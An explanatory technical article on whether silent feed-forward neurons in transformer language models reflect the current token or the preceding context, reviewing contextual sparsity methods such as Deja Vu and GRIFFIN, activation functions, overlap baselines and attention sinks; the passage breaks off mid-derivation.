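# Whether a silent neuron in a language model reflects the current token or the preceding context

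## What a silent neuron is, and how token and context reach it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs at each token a probability for every possible next one. Most of its parameters are in its feed-forward layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, at each token position. At any given position, a large share of the neurons may output zero or a negligibly small number. *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (Dong, Chen and Chi, 2024) cites earlier work showing that fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons in OPT-175B, a model Meta released in 2022, have a nonzero activation at a given token.

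Different neurons are silent at different points in a text, so something in the input must select them. It could be the current token, which is the one at the position where the activations are measured, or the preceding context (the prefix), which is all the tokens before it. A neuron might be silent at the word "bank" because of the word itself, because the paragraph so far has been about rivers, or because of the combination. This matters to people trying to work out what a neuron represents and to engineers who hope to save computation by skipping silent neurons. The engineers mostly rely on the contextual sparsity hypothesis, which holds that for each input, some small set of neurons and attention heads produces nearly the same output as the full model.

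### How earlier text gets to a neuron

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. That vector begins a running total at the token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Both layers take the running total as input, compute something from it and add the result back in. After $\ell$ blocks the stream at position $t$ is

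$$r_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current token, $a_t^{(k)}$ is what attention added in block $k$, and $m_t^{(k)}$ is what the feed-forward layer added.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads, and each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including $t$, with the weights summing to one. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at $t$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $A_{t,j}$ is its weight, and $W_O W_V$ is a fixed matrix that determines which information to copy. Elhage and colleagues also analyze a model with no layers. It can't move information between positions, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which.

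The feed-forward layer processes each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts. The consequence, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition, is that components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

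A feed-forward neuron therefore has no direct access to earlier text. If changing the prefix changes its activation, some attention head in the same block or an earlier one must have added something different to the vector at that position. Feed-forward layers in between may have transformed what the head added. Context can reach neurons even in the first block, because attention comes before the feed-forward layer there too. The vector also includes the current token's embedding, so the architecture allows a neuron's silence to depend almost wholly on the token or almost wholly on the context. Experiments are needed to measure how much each contributes.

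### Plain and gated layers

Older transformers, OPT among them, have a plain feed-forward layer:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position after normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size. The vector $h$ holds one activation per neuron, and $y$ is what the layer adds back to the stream. Neuron $i$'s pre-activation is the dot product of row $i$ of $W_1$ with $x$, plus a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ turns this into $h_i$. The neuron then adds $h_i$ times column $i$ of $W_2$ to the output, so it adds nothing when $h_i$ is zero.

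Most current models have a gated layer instead. Noam Shazeer proposed the SwiGLU version in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Each neuron now has two rows of input weights. One row's output, passed through the function SiLU, is the gate value, and the other row's output is the up value. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) calls their product the post-gating activation. This product reaches the output, so it is the natural meaning of "activation" in a gated layer. Some experiments measure only the gate value, however, and a neuron can be nearly silent by one measure but not by the other. For example, a neuron with a gate value of 0.02 and an up value of 30 has an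 activation of 0.6.

### What counts as silent

The strictest definition is exact zero. It needs no judgement from the experimenter, and a neuron that meets it contributes nothing at that position.

How often exact zeros occur depends almost entirely on the activation function. ReLU, the function in OPT, is $\max(0, z)$, so every pre-activation at or below zero becomes exactly zero. SiLU, which is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, is close to zero for strongly negative inputs (about −0.03 at $z = -5$) but equals zero only at $z = 0$. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained the same gated model of 1.5 billion parameters with each function in the gate. With ReLU, 94.8% of the gate values were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Developers use SiLU anyway because it trains better. Lomeli and colleagues suggest this is because ReLU has zero gradient for negative inputs,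 so a neuron whose input stays negative stops learning.

Exact zeros also occur in recent models. Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B uses a squared ReLU, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were exactly zero, with very little variation between batches of text. They also tracked a small transformer through training. About half of its activations were zero at the start, as expected if pre-activations are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the share quickly rose to 82% although the training objective didn't reward zeros. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a ReLU gate and found that, on average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active for a given token.

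For SwiGLU models, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. One option is to count a neuron as silent if the absolute value of its activation falls below a threshold. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, adapt the threshold to each vector by keeping the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to a fixed share of the vector's total and treating the rest as zero. Another option is top-k, which keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute activations and treats the others as silent, so in a layer of $n$ neurons the silent share is $1 - k/n$ at every position.

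The choice between a fixed threshold and top-$k$ affects what an experiment can show. Under a fixed threshold, 90% of a layer may be silent at one token and 70% at the next. Top-$k$ hides this difference because it fixes the number of silent neurons. A neuron can also drop out of the top $k$ without any change in its own activation, because the activations of other neurons have increased.

Neurons below the cut-off can still affect the model's output. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (MLSys 2026), Song, Yin and colleagues switched off the neurons with the smallest outputs and tested models on multiple-choice questions about everyday physics. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% of its accuracy with more than 60% of neurons off. Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a great deal of accuracy with fewer than 20% off. Szatkowski and colleagues are more optimistic about modern models.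 They measure the largest silent share at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy, and find that it tends to grow with model size and is generally highest for the post-gating activations. Both groups agree that in a model without exact zeros, the only way to tell whether the neurons below a given cut-off have any effect is to test the model's output.

### Token effect, context effect and interaction

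A neuron's activation is $h(t, c)$, where $t$ is the current token and $c$ is the prefix. For each way the input can matter, we can ask how the activation would change if we altered part of the input.

The token effect, $h(t', c) - h(t, c)$, is the change in $h$ when another token $t'$ replaces $t$ and the prefix $c$ stays the same. The context effect, $h(t, c') - h(t, c)$, is the change when another prefix $c'$ replaces $c$ and the token stays the same. The two prefixes should have the same length. Otherwise the token's position also changes, and the difference combines the effects of context and position.

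These two numbers do not always add up to the change that follows when token and prefix both change. What is left over is the interaction:

$$h(t', c') - h(t', c) - h(t, c') + h(t, c)$$

ReLU easily produces silent neurons. Suppose, for example, that a neuron has a bias of −1. The token "bank" adds 0.7 to its pre-activation, a passage about rivers adds 0.6, and other tokens and passages add nothing.

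| | Other passage | Passage about rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Other token | pre-activation −1.0, silent | pre-activation −0.4, silent |
| "bank" | pre-activation −0.3, silent | pre-activation 0.3, active |

Before the ReLU, the contributions of token and context add. After it, the neuron is active only for the pair. Changing only the token or only the context therefore has no effect when an experimenter starts from the top left cell, but silences the neuron when they start from the bottom right. An experimenter who started only from the top left might conclude that neither token nor context mattered. Avoiding this mistake requires all four cells, which a crossed design provides by having every token appear after every prefix.

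In the same example, replacing the passage moved the pre-activation from −1.0 to −0.4, but the activation stayed at zero. A neuron can therefore be silent in both contexts even though its pre-activation depends on context.

Real models have further sources of interaction. The attention weights at a position depend on the current token, so the token partly determines which earlier words get copied in. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its length, so a large contribution from context shrinks the token's share. In a gated layer, the gate value and the up value each contain a part due to the token and a part due to the context, and multiplying them produces cross terms that can't be assigned to either alone. Because these effects repeat in every block, deeper layers should have more interaction, though the formulas don't determine how much.

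The last component is the baseline overlap, which is the overlap that remains between the active sets (the neurons that are not silent) of two positions with different tokens and different prefixes. Part of it is coincidence, and part comes from neurons that behave the same way almost everywhere. When Lomeli and colleagues trained their model with ReLU from the start, a large fraction of the gate's weight rows ended up close to zero, leaving what they call dead neurons. A dead neuron is silent for every token and every prefix, so its silence at two positions is not evidence that they share either one.

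### Measuring overlap, and what chance would give

Most of the experiments on this question compare active sets with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons the two sets share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. When two sets of neurons are the same size and partly overlap, their Jaccard similarity is lower than the fraction of neurons they share. For example, if they share half their neurons, it is one third.

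To find the chance level, suppose that each neuron is active with probability $p$, independently at each of two positions. A neuron belongs to both active sets with probability $p^2$ and to at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. In a layer with thousands of neurons the Jaccard similarity will then be very close to

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

With 5% of neurons active, this is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026. But about 90% of the neurons ($0.95^2$) are silent at both positions. The same two unrelated positions can therefore appear to agree closely or hardly at all, depending on whether we count shared silent neurons or compare active sets. A claim that two positions "share 90% of their silent neurons" can't be interpreted without knowing how many neurons are active.

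| Share of neurons active | Silent at both positions, by chance | Jaccard of active sets, by chance | Cosine of on/off patterns, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 16% | 71% | 0.087 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The 16% row roughly matches the ReLU-gated model of Cetin and colleagues. The 50% row applies to any study that counts the top half of a layer as active. In such a study, two random halves would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

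The independence formula gives only a lower bound on the chance Jaccard, because neurons differ in how often they are active. If the average stays at 5%, but 2% of the neurons are active everywhere and the other 98% are active about 3% of the time, the chance Jaccard rises from 0.026 to about 0.26, even though neither token nor context has any effect. A proper baseline therefore comes from pairs of unrelated positions in the same model and layer.

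Jaccard similarity is also harder to interpret when the sets differ in size. If one position has 30 active neurons and another has 300, their similarity cannot exceed 0.1, even when the larger set contains the smaller. Cetin and colleagues found gaps this large in a sparser version of their model, trained with a penalty on activation size. It averaged fewer than 30 active neurons per layer, but the tokens with the most active neurons often had more than ten times their layer's average. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nlm" activated the fewest neurons, while "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among the tokens that activated the most.

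Cosine similarity compares the activations themselves, without any cut-off. For two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Large activations dominate it, so two positions can have a high cosine because of a handful of strong neurons while most of their active sets differ.

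The cosine expected by chance depends on whether activations can be negative. In a SwiGLU layer they can be, and if they average out to zero, unrelated vectors have a cosine near 0, give or take about 0.013 in a layer of 5,632 neurons. ReLU outputs in a plain layer are never negative, so every neuron that is active at both positions raises the cosine. If each neuron is marked only as on or off, the chance cosine is $p$, the fraction of neurons that are active. If the pre-activations follow a normal distribution centred on zero, half the neurons are active and the chance cosine of the ReLU outputs is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance in the SwiGLU layer but not in this ReLU layer.

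### The first position

The first token in every sequence is an exception. It has nothing before it, so each attention head gives it a weight of one on itself. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out that attention at this position therefore reduces to a fixed linear map, the same for every prompt. According to the paper, this map moves the first token's vector towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies vectors that lie along that direction. A few entries of the residual stream then become several orders of magnitude larger than usual. These entries are called massive activations, but they are not activations of feed-forward neurons. In Llama 2 7B they arise in the second of 32 blocks and last until the second-to-last block.

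Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations there. Normalisation then rescales the vector. Because a few huge entries dominate it, rescaling shrinks all the others towards zero, and the vectors of different first tokens come out nearly identical. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network therefore receive nearly the same input whatever the first token is, so nearly the same neurons will be active at that position, and the token effect in those layers will be close to zero.

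First positions also tend to be attention sinks, where many heads at later positions put a large share of their attention weight regardless of the token there. Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but when Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step, the massive activations shrank to about a seventh of their size and the sinks stayed. Sinks are absent from the earliest layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found no head focused on the first token in the first two layers of three models with about a billion parameters each, at any of the ten training stages sampled.

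Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence marker before the text, so heavy attention to the first position could come from the marker, the position or both. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by moving the marker to position 16 and measuring the share of attention heads that give a position more than 0.3 of their weight on average. In Llama 2 7B, that share rose from almost nothing to 0.76 at position 16 and stayed at 0.92 at the first position, which now held an ordinary token, so both the marker and the position matter in that model. In Mistral 7B, the share at the first position fell from 0.98 to 0.17 without the marker.

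They then removed the marker and forced an ordinary token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The measure rose from 0.007 to 0.84 in Llama 2 7B, but the effect was again weak in Mistral, where it rose from 0.04 to 0.15. Changing the positional signal of the first token had little effect in most of the five models. The trigger therefore seems to be that nothing from other tokens is mixed in, more than the token's position in the sequence. Full stops and newlines can reach a similar state later in a text because, as Sun and colleagues found, early attention heads at those tokens put much of their weight on the token itself, whatever came before.

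This matters for any experiment that compares a token in context with the same token alone. A token given to the model alone is in first position unless a marker precedes it. Its active set in the middle layers reflects the unusual state of a vector with no context, so it is a poor measure of "the token's own contribution". The set may also be unusually large, since Cetin and colleagues found that the number of active neurons was far higher at the very first positions and fell off exponentially after them. A difference in size alone lowers the Jaccard similarity between two sets. In an average over all positions, the problem shrinks as sequences get longer, because the first position makes up 6% of a 16-token sequence and 0.05% of a 2,048-token one.

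## The Deja Vu test of contextual sparsity

The contextual sparsity hypothesis came out of an attempt to make text generation faster. A model that generates one token at a time has to fetch its weights from memory for every token, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that generating 128 tokens with OPT-175B takes 2,600 milliseconds of fetching and 18 milliseconds of computation. About two thirds of the data fetched is for feed-forward layers. A system that could predict which neurons would be silent would not need to fetch their weights.

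### Three kinds of sparsity

According to the hypothesis, the small set of heads and neurons that can stand in for the whole model depends on the input. Liu and colleagues contrast this with two simpler possibilities. Under static sparsity, the same components are dispensable for every input, as ordinary pruning assumes. Under non-contextual dynamic sparsity, the set depends only on the current token, so "bank" would have the same active set in every text. Under contextual dynamic sparsity, the set also depends on how the token interacts with the others.

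If $S$ is the set of components that the model needs, $t$ the current token and $c$ the prefix, the possibilities are

$$S \;\text{(static)}, \qquad S(t) \;\text{(token only)}, \qquad S(t, c) \;\text{(token in context)}$$

To show that the set $S$ depends on the context $c$, an experimenter would have to find that $S$ changes when $c$ changes and the current token $t$ stays the same. Liu and colleagues' formal hypothesis is weaker. It requires only that $S$ depend on the input, so a set that depended on the current token alone would satisfy it.

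### The two-pass test

Liu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on OPT-30B, OPT-66B and OPT-175B, with inputs that included science questions (OpenBookQA) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They ran the full model on an input and recorded which heads and neurons had large outputs. Then they ran the input again with only those heads and neurons switched on. The two runs gave similar predictions on every task.

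The second run could omit up to 95% of the neurons and up to 80% of the attention heads. OPT-175B has twice as many weights in its feed-forward layers as in attention, so omitting the maximum share of both would remove 90% of the weights, but Liu and colleagues put the total at around 85%.

The result for neurons is less surprising than the result for heads. Fewer than 5% of OPT's neurons are active at a given token and the rest output zero, so the second run has to match the first when those are switched off. Attention has no ReLU to set a head's output to zero. Liu and colleagues found that heads with small outputs tend to spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, while the useful heads concentrate on a few.

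The test shows that a small set of components is enough to reproduce the output, but it can't show what selects them. Both the token and the prefix have already affected a neuron when the first run records it as active, and the second run uses the same token and prefix. If every vocabulary item had its own fixed list of active neurons, whatever the text, the first run would record that list and the second would reproduce the output. A model would also pass if its active neurons depended only on the topic of the text and stayed the same from one word to the next.

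Liu and colleagues checked that different examples use different components, which rules out a purely static set. They also processed several inputs together and counted the neurons needed for at least one of them. This count grew more slowly than the number of inputs, which they interpret as evidence that some neurons are needed for many inputs and others for few. But some slowing would occur by chance. Eight random sets that each contain 5% of a layer cover 34% of it between them, rather than 40%, and 32 such sets cover 81%. Only growth slower than this is evidence that some neurons are needed for many inputs.

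### The token-only comparison

One experiment in the paper compares the token alone with the token in context. Liu and colleagues report that predicting the active components from the token alone is inaccurate, and that accurate prediction needs vectors with enough contextual information. Their token-only test used no trained predictor. They fed the token's original embedding, the vector that the model looks up before the first block, directly into every block and recorded which components had large outputs. They then ran the model normally with only those components switched on. The model lost accuracy even with just 50% of its components removed. When they chose the components from each layer's real input instead, average accuracy held with up to 75% removed.

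The trouble is that the raw embedding lacks more than context. A neuron in block $\ell$ normally receives a normalised version of

$$e_t + \sum_{k<\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right) + a_t^{(\ell)}$$

and the comparison gives it only $e_t$. This leaves out the attention outputs $a$, which bring in the prefix. It also leaves out the feed-forward outputs $m$ from all earlier blocks, and part of what those layers compute depends on the token alone.

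If a model's attention layers added nothing, the current token alone would determine every active set. The raw embedding could still pick the wrong neurons in block 40, because the weights there have adapted to vectors that 39 feed-forward layers have already changed. The comparison could therefore make token-only prediction look poor even in such a model.

Other measurements in the same paper suggest that this problem is serious. Liu and colleagues compared the vectors entering successive layers of OPT-175B and found a cosine similarity of around 0.99 from the second layer on. The biggest change came in the first layer, so the raw embedding is a poor approximation of what the second layer receives. Small changes also accumulate. If each layer turned the vector in an unrelated direction, a similarity of 0.99 per layer would fall to about 0.6 after 50 layers.

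Another difficulty is that Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the whole model, and a wrong choice in one block distorts the input to all later ones. The recorded components also appear to include attention heads, so the drop in accuracy may not come from neurons alone. We therefore don't know how many active neurons the predictions from the raw embedding missed in any one layer. A fairer test would train predictors from the token's identity alone and count how many of the active neurons they found in each layer.

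The comparison is still evidence against the simplest token-only account, in which each neuron responds directly to the embedding of the current token. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from missing context rather than missing processing.

### What the predictor's accuracy can show

Deja Vu uses a small two-layer network to predict which neurons in each feed-forward layer will be active. Liu and colleagues ran the full model on 500 random samples of web text, labelled each neuron by whether its output exceeded a threshold, and trained the small network to predict those labels. The network's input is the residual-stream vector at the current position. The paper often calls this vector the "token embedding", which can be misleading because after the first attention layer the vector also contains information that attention has copied from earlier tokens.

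These predictors work well on OPT. With 85% of the neurons in OPT-175B switched off and attention left intact, perplexity on web text was 7.74, compared with 7.72 for the full model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The predictors' validation accuracy was over 99% in the early layers and about 93% in the last ones.

This accuracy cannot be attributed to context in particular. The predictor receives the same vector as the neurons, and that vector completely determines which neurons are active, whether its information came from the token or the prefix. A predictor of this kind would do equally well in a model where context had no influence. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the task as a search for the rows of the weight matrix that have the largest dot products with the input. They also tried a standard search algorithm in place of the trained network. On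 OPT-1.3B with 90% sparsity, it raised perplexity only from 14.2 to 14.4, but it was too slow to be useful.

The percentages also need a baseline. If validation accuracy means the share of neurons that the predictor labels correctly, then in a layer with 5% of neurons active, a predictor that labeled every neuron silent would score 95%. The model's performance with the predictors running is better evidence that they find the neurons that matter.

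To save time, the system can run a layer's predictor early, on the vector from before the attention layer in the same block. This reduces accuracy only a little because one attention layer usually changes the vector only slightly. In the first block, this earlier vector contains only the token and its position, so a predictor that used it would be a properly trained token-only predictor. Its accuracy would be more informative than the raw-embedding comparison, at least for that layer, but Liu and colleagues give a single figure for all the early layers.

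### What happened in gated models

Liu and colleagues' own results already suggested that the findings for OPT might not carry over to other models. When they applied the method to BLOOM, another large open model, they silenced only 30% of the neurons and attributed the lower figure to BLOOM's different activation function.

The results for Llama 2 7B, which has a gated feed-forward layer with SiLU, were much worse. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under Deja Vu the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 45.83 to 27.02. Its score on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles with two options each, fell from 74.11 to 50.2. Guessing would give 25 on MMLU and 50 on Winogrande, so the model had lost nearly all its ability on both tests.

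This could mean that no small set of neurons is sufficient in Llama 2, or that one exists and the predictors failed to find it. Some of the same researchers had separated these possibilities two years earlier. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*, first computed every neuron's output and then discarded the small ones, which is close to the two-pass test. They set the threshold for each layer by limiting the error

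$$\mathrm{CETT}(y) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} n_i(y) \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(y) \right\rVert}$$

where $y$ is the layer's input, $n_i(y)$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the output, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of discarded neurons and $\mathrm{MLP}(y)$ is the full output of the layer. At a limit of 0.2, they could discard 67% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B with almost no loss. Then they trained Deja Vu's predictors to make the same choice without computing the outputs first.

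| Llama 2 7B | Components switched off | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | none | 45.83 | 74.11 |
| Neurons, by measured output | 67% of neurons | 45.62 | 73.88 |
| Neurons, by predictor | 30% of neurons | – | 57.3 |
| Heads, by measured output | 44% of heads | 44.63 | 73.24 |
| Heads, by predictor | 38% of heads | 27.45 | 61.88 |
| Deja Vu, in Yang and colleagues | not given | 27.02 | 50.2 |

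A reduced set of neurons was therefore still enough in Llama 2, but the attempt to predict that set failed. The collapse on MMLU may have as much to do with attention heads as with neurons, since predicting the heads alone lowered the score in the table to 27.45. If the test that Yang and colleagues report included head prediction, as the original system does, their figure can't show how predictable the neurons are.

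Ma and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the needed neurons that a predictor selects. When the predictor had to switch off 65% of the neurons in each layer, its recall was 49%, only modestly better than the 35% expected from choosing the remaining neurons at random. They cite a recall of 92% for ProSparse, which replaces a model's activation function with a variant of ReLU and fine-tunes the model, even though the predictor there switched off 79% of the neurons.

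The activation function is a likely reason for the difference. With ReLU, the predictor only has to predict whether a pre-activation is above or below a fixed threshold. In a SwiGLU layer it has to predict the size of a product, and many neurons fall just above or below the cut-off. Ma and colleagues also tried a predictor with the same gated structure as the layer. With half the neurons switched off, its recall was 67%, no better than the 69% that the simpler predictor averaged over the first eight layers. Recall rose to 78% only when they also gave the gated predictor some of the layer's own weights. So the information was present in the vector, but extracting it took nearly as much computation as running the layer.

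Three months later, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *First Activations Matter*, offered a different explanation, one that makes context the cause. They argue that in models without ReLU, the importance of each weight shifts with the preceding tokens, so a predictor trained on some histories fails on others. Their derivation adds up the gradients of a simplified loss over all the tokens so far and arrives at

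$$\Theta_i = |V| \cdot \nabla L_i + \Theta_{i-1}$$

where $\Theta_i$ is the importance of the weights at token $i$, $V$ is the output weight matrix and $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient at that token. Since $\Theta_{i-1}$ contains the terms for all earlier tokens, importance depends on history.

This derivation is a poor fit for a model that is generating text, because the model's weights are fixed and it accumulates no gradients from one token to the next. Earlier tokens affect a neuron through attention, which the derivation leaves out. They also do so in OPT, where the predictors work well, so dependence on the prefix can't by itself explain why the predictors fail in Llama 2. The predictor's input also already contains what attention has gathered from the prefix.

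### What remains where almost nothing is exactly zero

Converting gated models to ReLU would bring back the exact zeros but lower the models' quality. According to *ReLU$^2$ Wins* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 69.6 on six benchmarks with SwiGLU and 63.5 with a ReLU gate. Most later work has instead left the models unchanged and looked for activations that can be dropped.

Tests of contextual sparsity have usually found that about half of a model's activations are dispensable. *CATS*, which introduced a thresholded activation function, often kept Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B within 1–2% of their original performance at 50% sparsity, without retraining. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2025) reached 40–50% sparsity across the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families with little loss. Its method zeroes small entries in hidden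 vectors throughout the model, so that figure is not the share of neurons that are silent.

Szatkowski and colleagues tested more recent models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They argue that this "functional" sparsity is a universal property of language models, even though nothing in the architecture produces zeros. They also found it in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. But the share of activations a model can do without varied widely between tasks, and in larger models it was higher after instruction tuning. They conclude that predictors and thresholds fitted to one dataset are liable to fail on another.

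Newer models may also have fewer neurons that can be discarded. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the same error limit allowed 67% of neurons to be discarded in Llama 2 7B but only 46% in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B also lost more performance, with its MMLU score falling from 66.6 to 63.9. Song and colleagues found a much larger loss in the same model with fewer than 20% of neurons off. The two groups used different tests and rules for choosing neurons, and either difference could explain some of the gap.

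Song and colleagues did much better when they scored each neuron by $\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,x$ instead of by the size of its output, where $x$ is the neuron's output and $F$ is the model's. This score estimates how much $F$ would change if the neuron were off. A neuron with an output of 0.1 and a gradient of 2 scores 0.2, while one with an output of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05. After correcting for the way neurons in different layers affect one another's scores, they could switch off up to 70% of neurons in models including Llama 3 and Gemma, with less than 5% loss of accuracy on question answering and summarisation.

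This supports the idea that a limited, input-dependent set of neurons is enough, but the neurons outside that set need not be silent. Some have large activations that barely affect the final output. A study that selects neurons by attribution therefore measures something different from one that identifies neurons with activations close to zero, and we shouldn't expect the token and the prefix to contribute in the same proportions to both.

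The original hypothesis still fits recent models that use ReLU or squared ReLU, such as Nemotron-H-8B, because most of their activations are exactly zero. For SwiGLU models, the evidence supports a weaker version, in which perhaps a third to a half of the neurons are enough to approximate the full model's output, compared with a twentieth in OPT.

The neurons below the cut-off in these models may also contribute something that depends little on the particular input. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, presented at ICML 2026, attributes the loss of accuracy at high sparsity to a shift in the model's internal vectors. Its remedy, adding a small set of learned vectors that are the same for every input, restored performance in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Constant vectors can't carry information about the current token or the prefix, so part of what the discarded neurons contributed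 was probably a constant offset unrelated to either.

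## Shared activation patterns within a sequence: the GRIFFIN study

Deja Vu selects a new set of neurons at every token. In the study that introduced GRIFFIN, a method for faster text generation, Dong and colleagues found that a single set can often be used for a whole text. The tokens in a sequence tend to share the neurons with the largest relative activations, a pattern Dong and colleagues call flocking. It occurs in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, neither of which uses ReLU.

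Context is the obvious explanation when the tokens of one text share neurons that are weak in other texts, but repeated words, or neurons that are strong in every text, could produce much of the same pattern.

### Measuring flocking

Let $z_{t,j}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, in a sequence of $S$ tokens. Dong and colleagues scale each token's activations to unit length and then compute one score per neuron for the whole sequence:

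$$\bar z_{t,j} = \frac{z_{t,j}}{\lVert z_t \rVert}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{S} \bar z_{t,j}^{\,2}}$$

The scaling makes every token contribute the same total to the squared scores, so a few tokens with very large activations can't dominate them. The $k$ neurons with the highest scores form the sequence's set.

The evidence that tokens in a sequence share activation patterns is visual. Dong and colleagues plotted the size of $\bar z_{t,j}$ for 512 neurons and 512 tokens of a book, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. Neurons that were strongly active at one token were strongly active at many others, which produced dark vertical streaks in the plots. The streaks appeared in nearly every layer and were clearer in Gemma than in Llama 2.

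The GRIFFIN study compared sequences by calculating the Jaccard similarity between the top-$k$ sets of every pair of WikiText samples. In most layers of both models, the overlap was low unless $k$ was large. Some of the rise with $k$ is due to chance, since two random halves of a layer have a similarity of 0.33.

These measurements are hard to compare because the plots compare individual tokens, while the Jaccard figures compare sets that each summarise a whole sequence. A direct test would use the same measure to calculate the overlap between two tokens from the same text and between two tokens from different texts.

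### Generating text with half the neurons

GRIFFIN runs the full model on the prompt, calculates $s_j$ in every layer and keeps the half of the neurons with the highest $s_j$. The model then generates its whole answer using only those neurons. Dong and colleagues compared this with static magnitude pruning, which keeps the neurons with the largest input weights regardless of the text.

| Llama 2 7B | HellaSwag | BoolQ | XSum (Rouge-1) |
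|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 57.16 | 77.71 | 27.15 |
| GRIFFIN, half the neurons | 57.11 | 73.15 | 24.75 |
| Magnitude pruning, half the neurons | 57.12 | 66.54 | 9.71 |

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and in BoolQ it answers a yes-or-no question. In XSum it summarises a news article in one sentence, and Rouge-1 measures how many words that summary shares with a reference summary.

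The HellaSwag result provides little evidence about neuron selection, because magnitude pruning did just as well. Classification normally involves no generation, so Dong and colleagues ran the full model on every input token except the last and used the reduced layers only for that token. XSum is a harder test because the reduced layers have to produce the whole summary.

GRIFFIN's 15-point lead over magnitude pruning on XSum could come from choosing neurons to suit each article, or simply from using activations, which magnitude pruning ignores. To separate these possibilities, Dong and colleagues used the activation score to choose one fixed set of neurons for all articles.

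| XSum (Rouge-1), half the neurons kept | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from each prompt (GRIFFIN) | 24.75 | 25.86 |
| Chosen from 16 prompts together | 23.75 | 24.37 |
| Chosen from all prompts in the dataset | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| Chosen from the worked example in the prompt | 21.11 | 19.76 |

In Llama 2, using the same set of neurons for the whole dataset achieved about nine tenths of GRIFFIN's improvement over magnitude pruning. Choosing neurons for each article separately added only 1.5 points in Llama 2, but 3.4 in Gemma.

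### Whether context is the cause

GRIFFIN could work even in a model where context had no effect on neurons. Suppose that every vocabulary item $v$ always produced the same relative activations $\bar z_{v,j}$. If $v$ occurs $n_v$ times in a text, then

$$s_j^2 = \sum_v n_v \, \bar z_{v,j}^{\,2}$$

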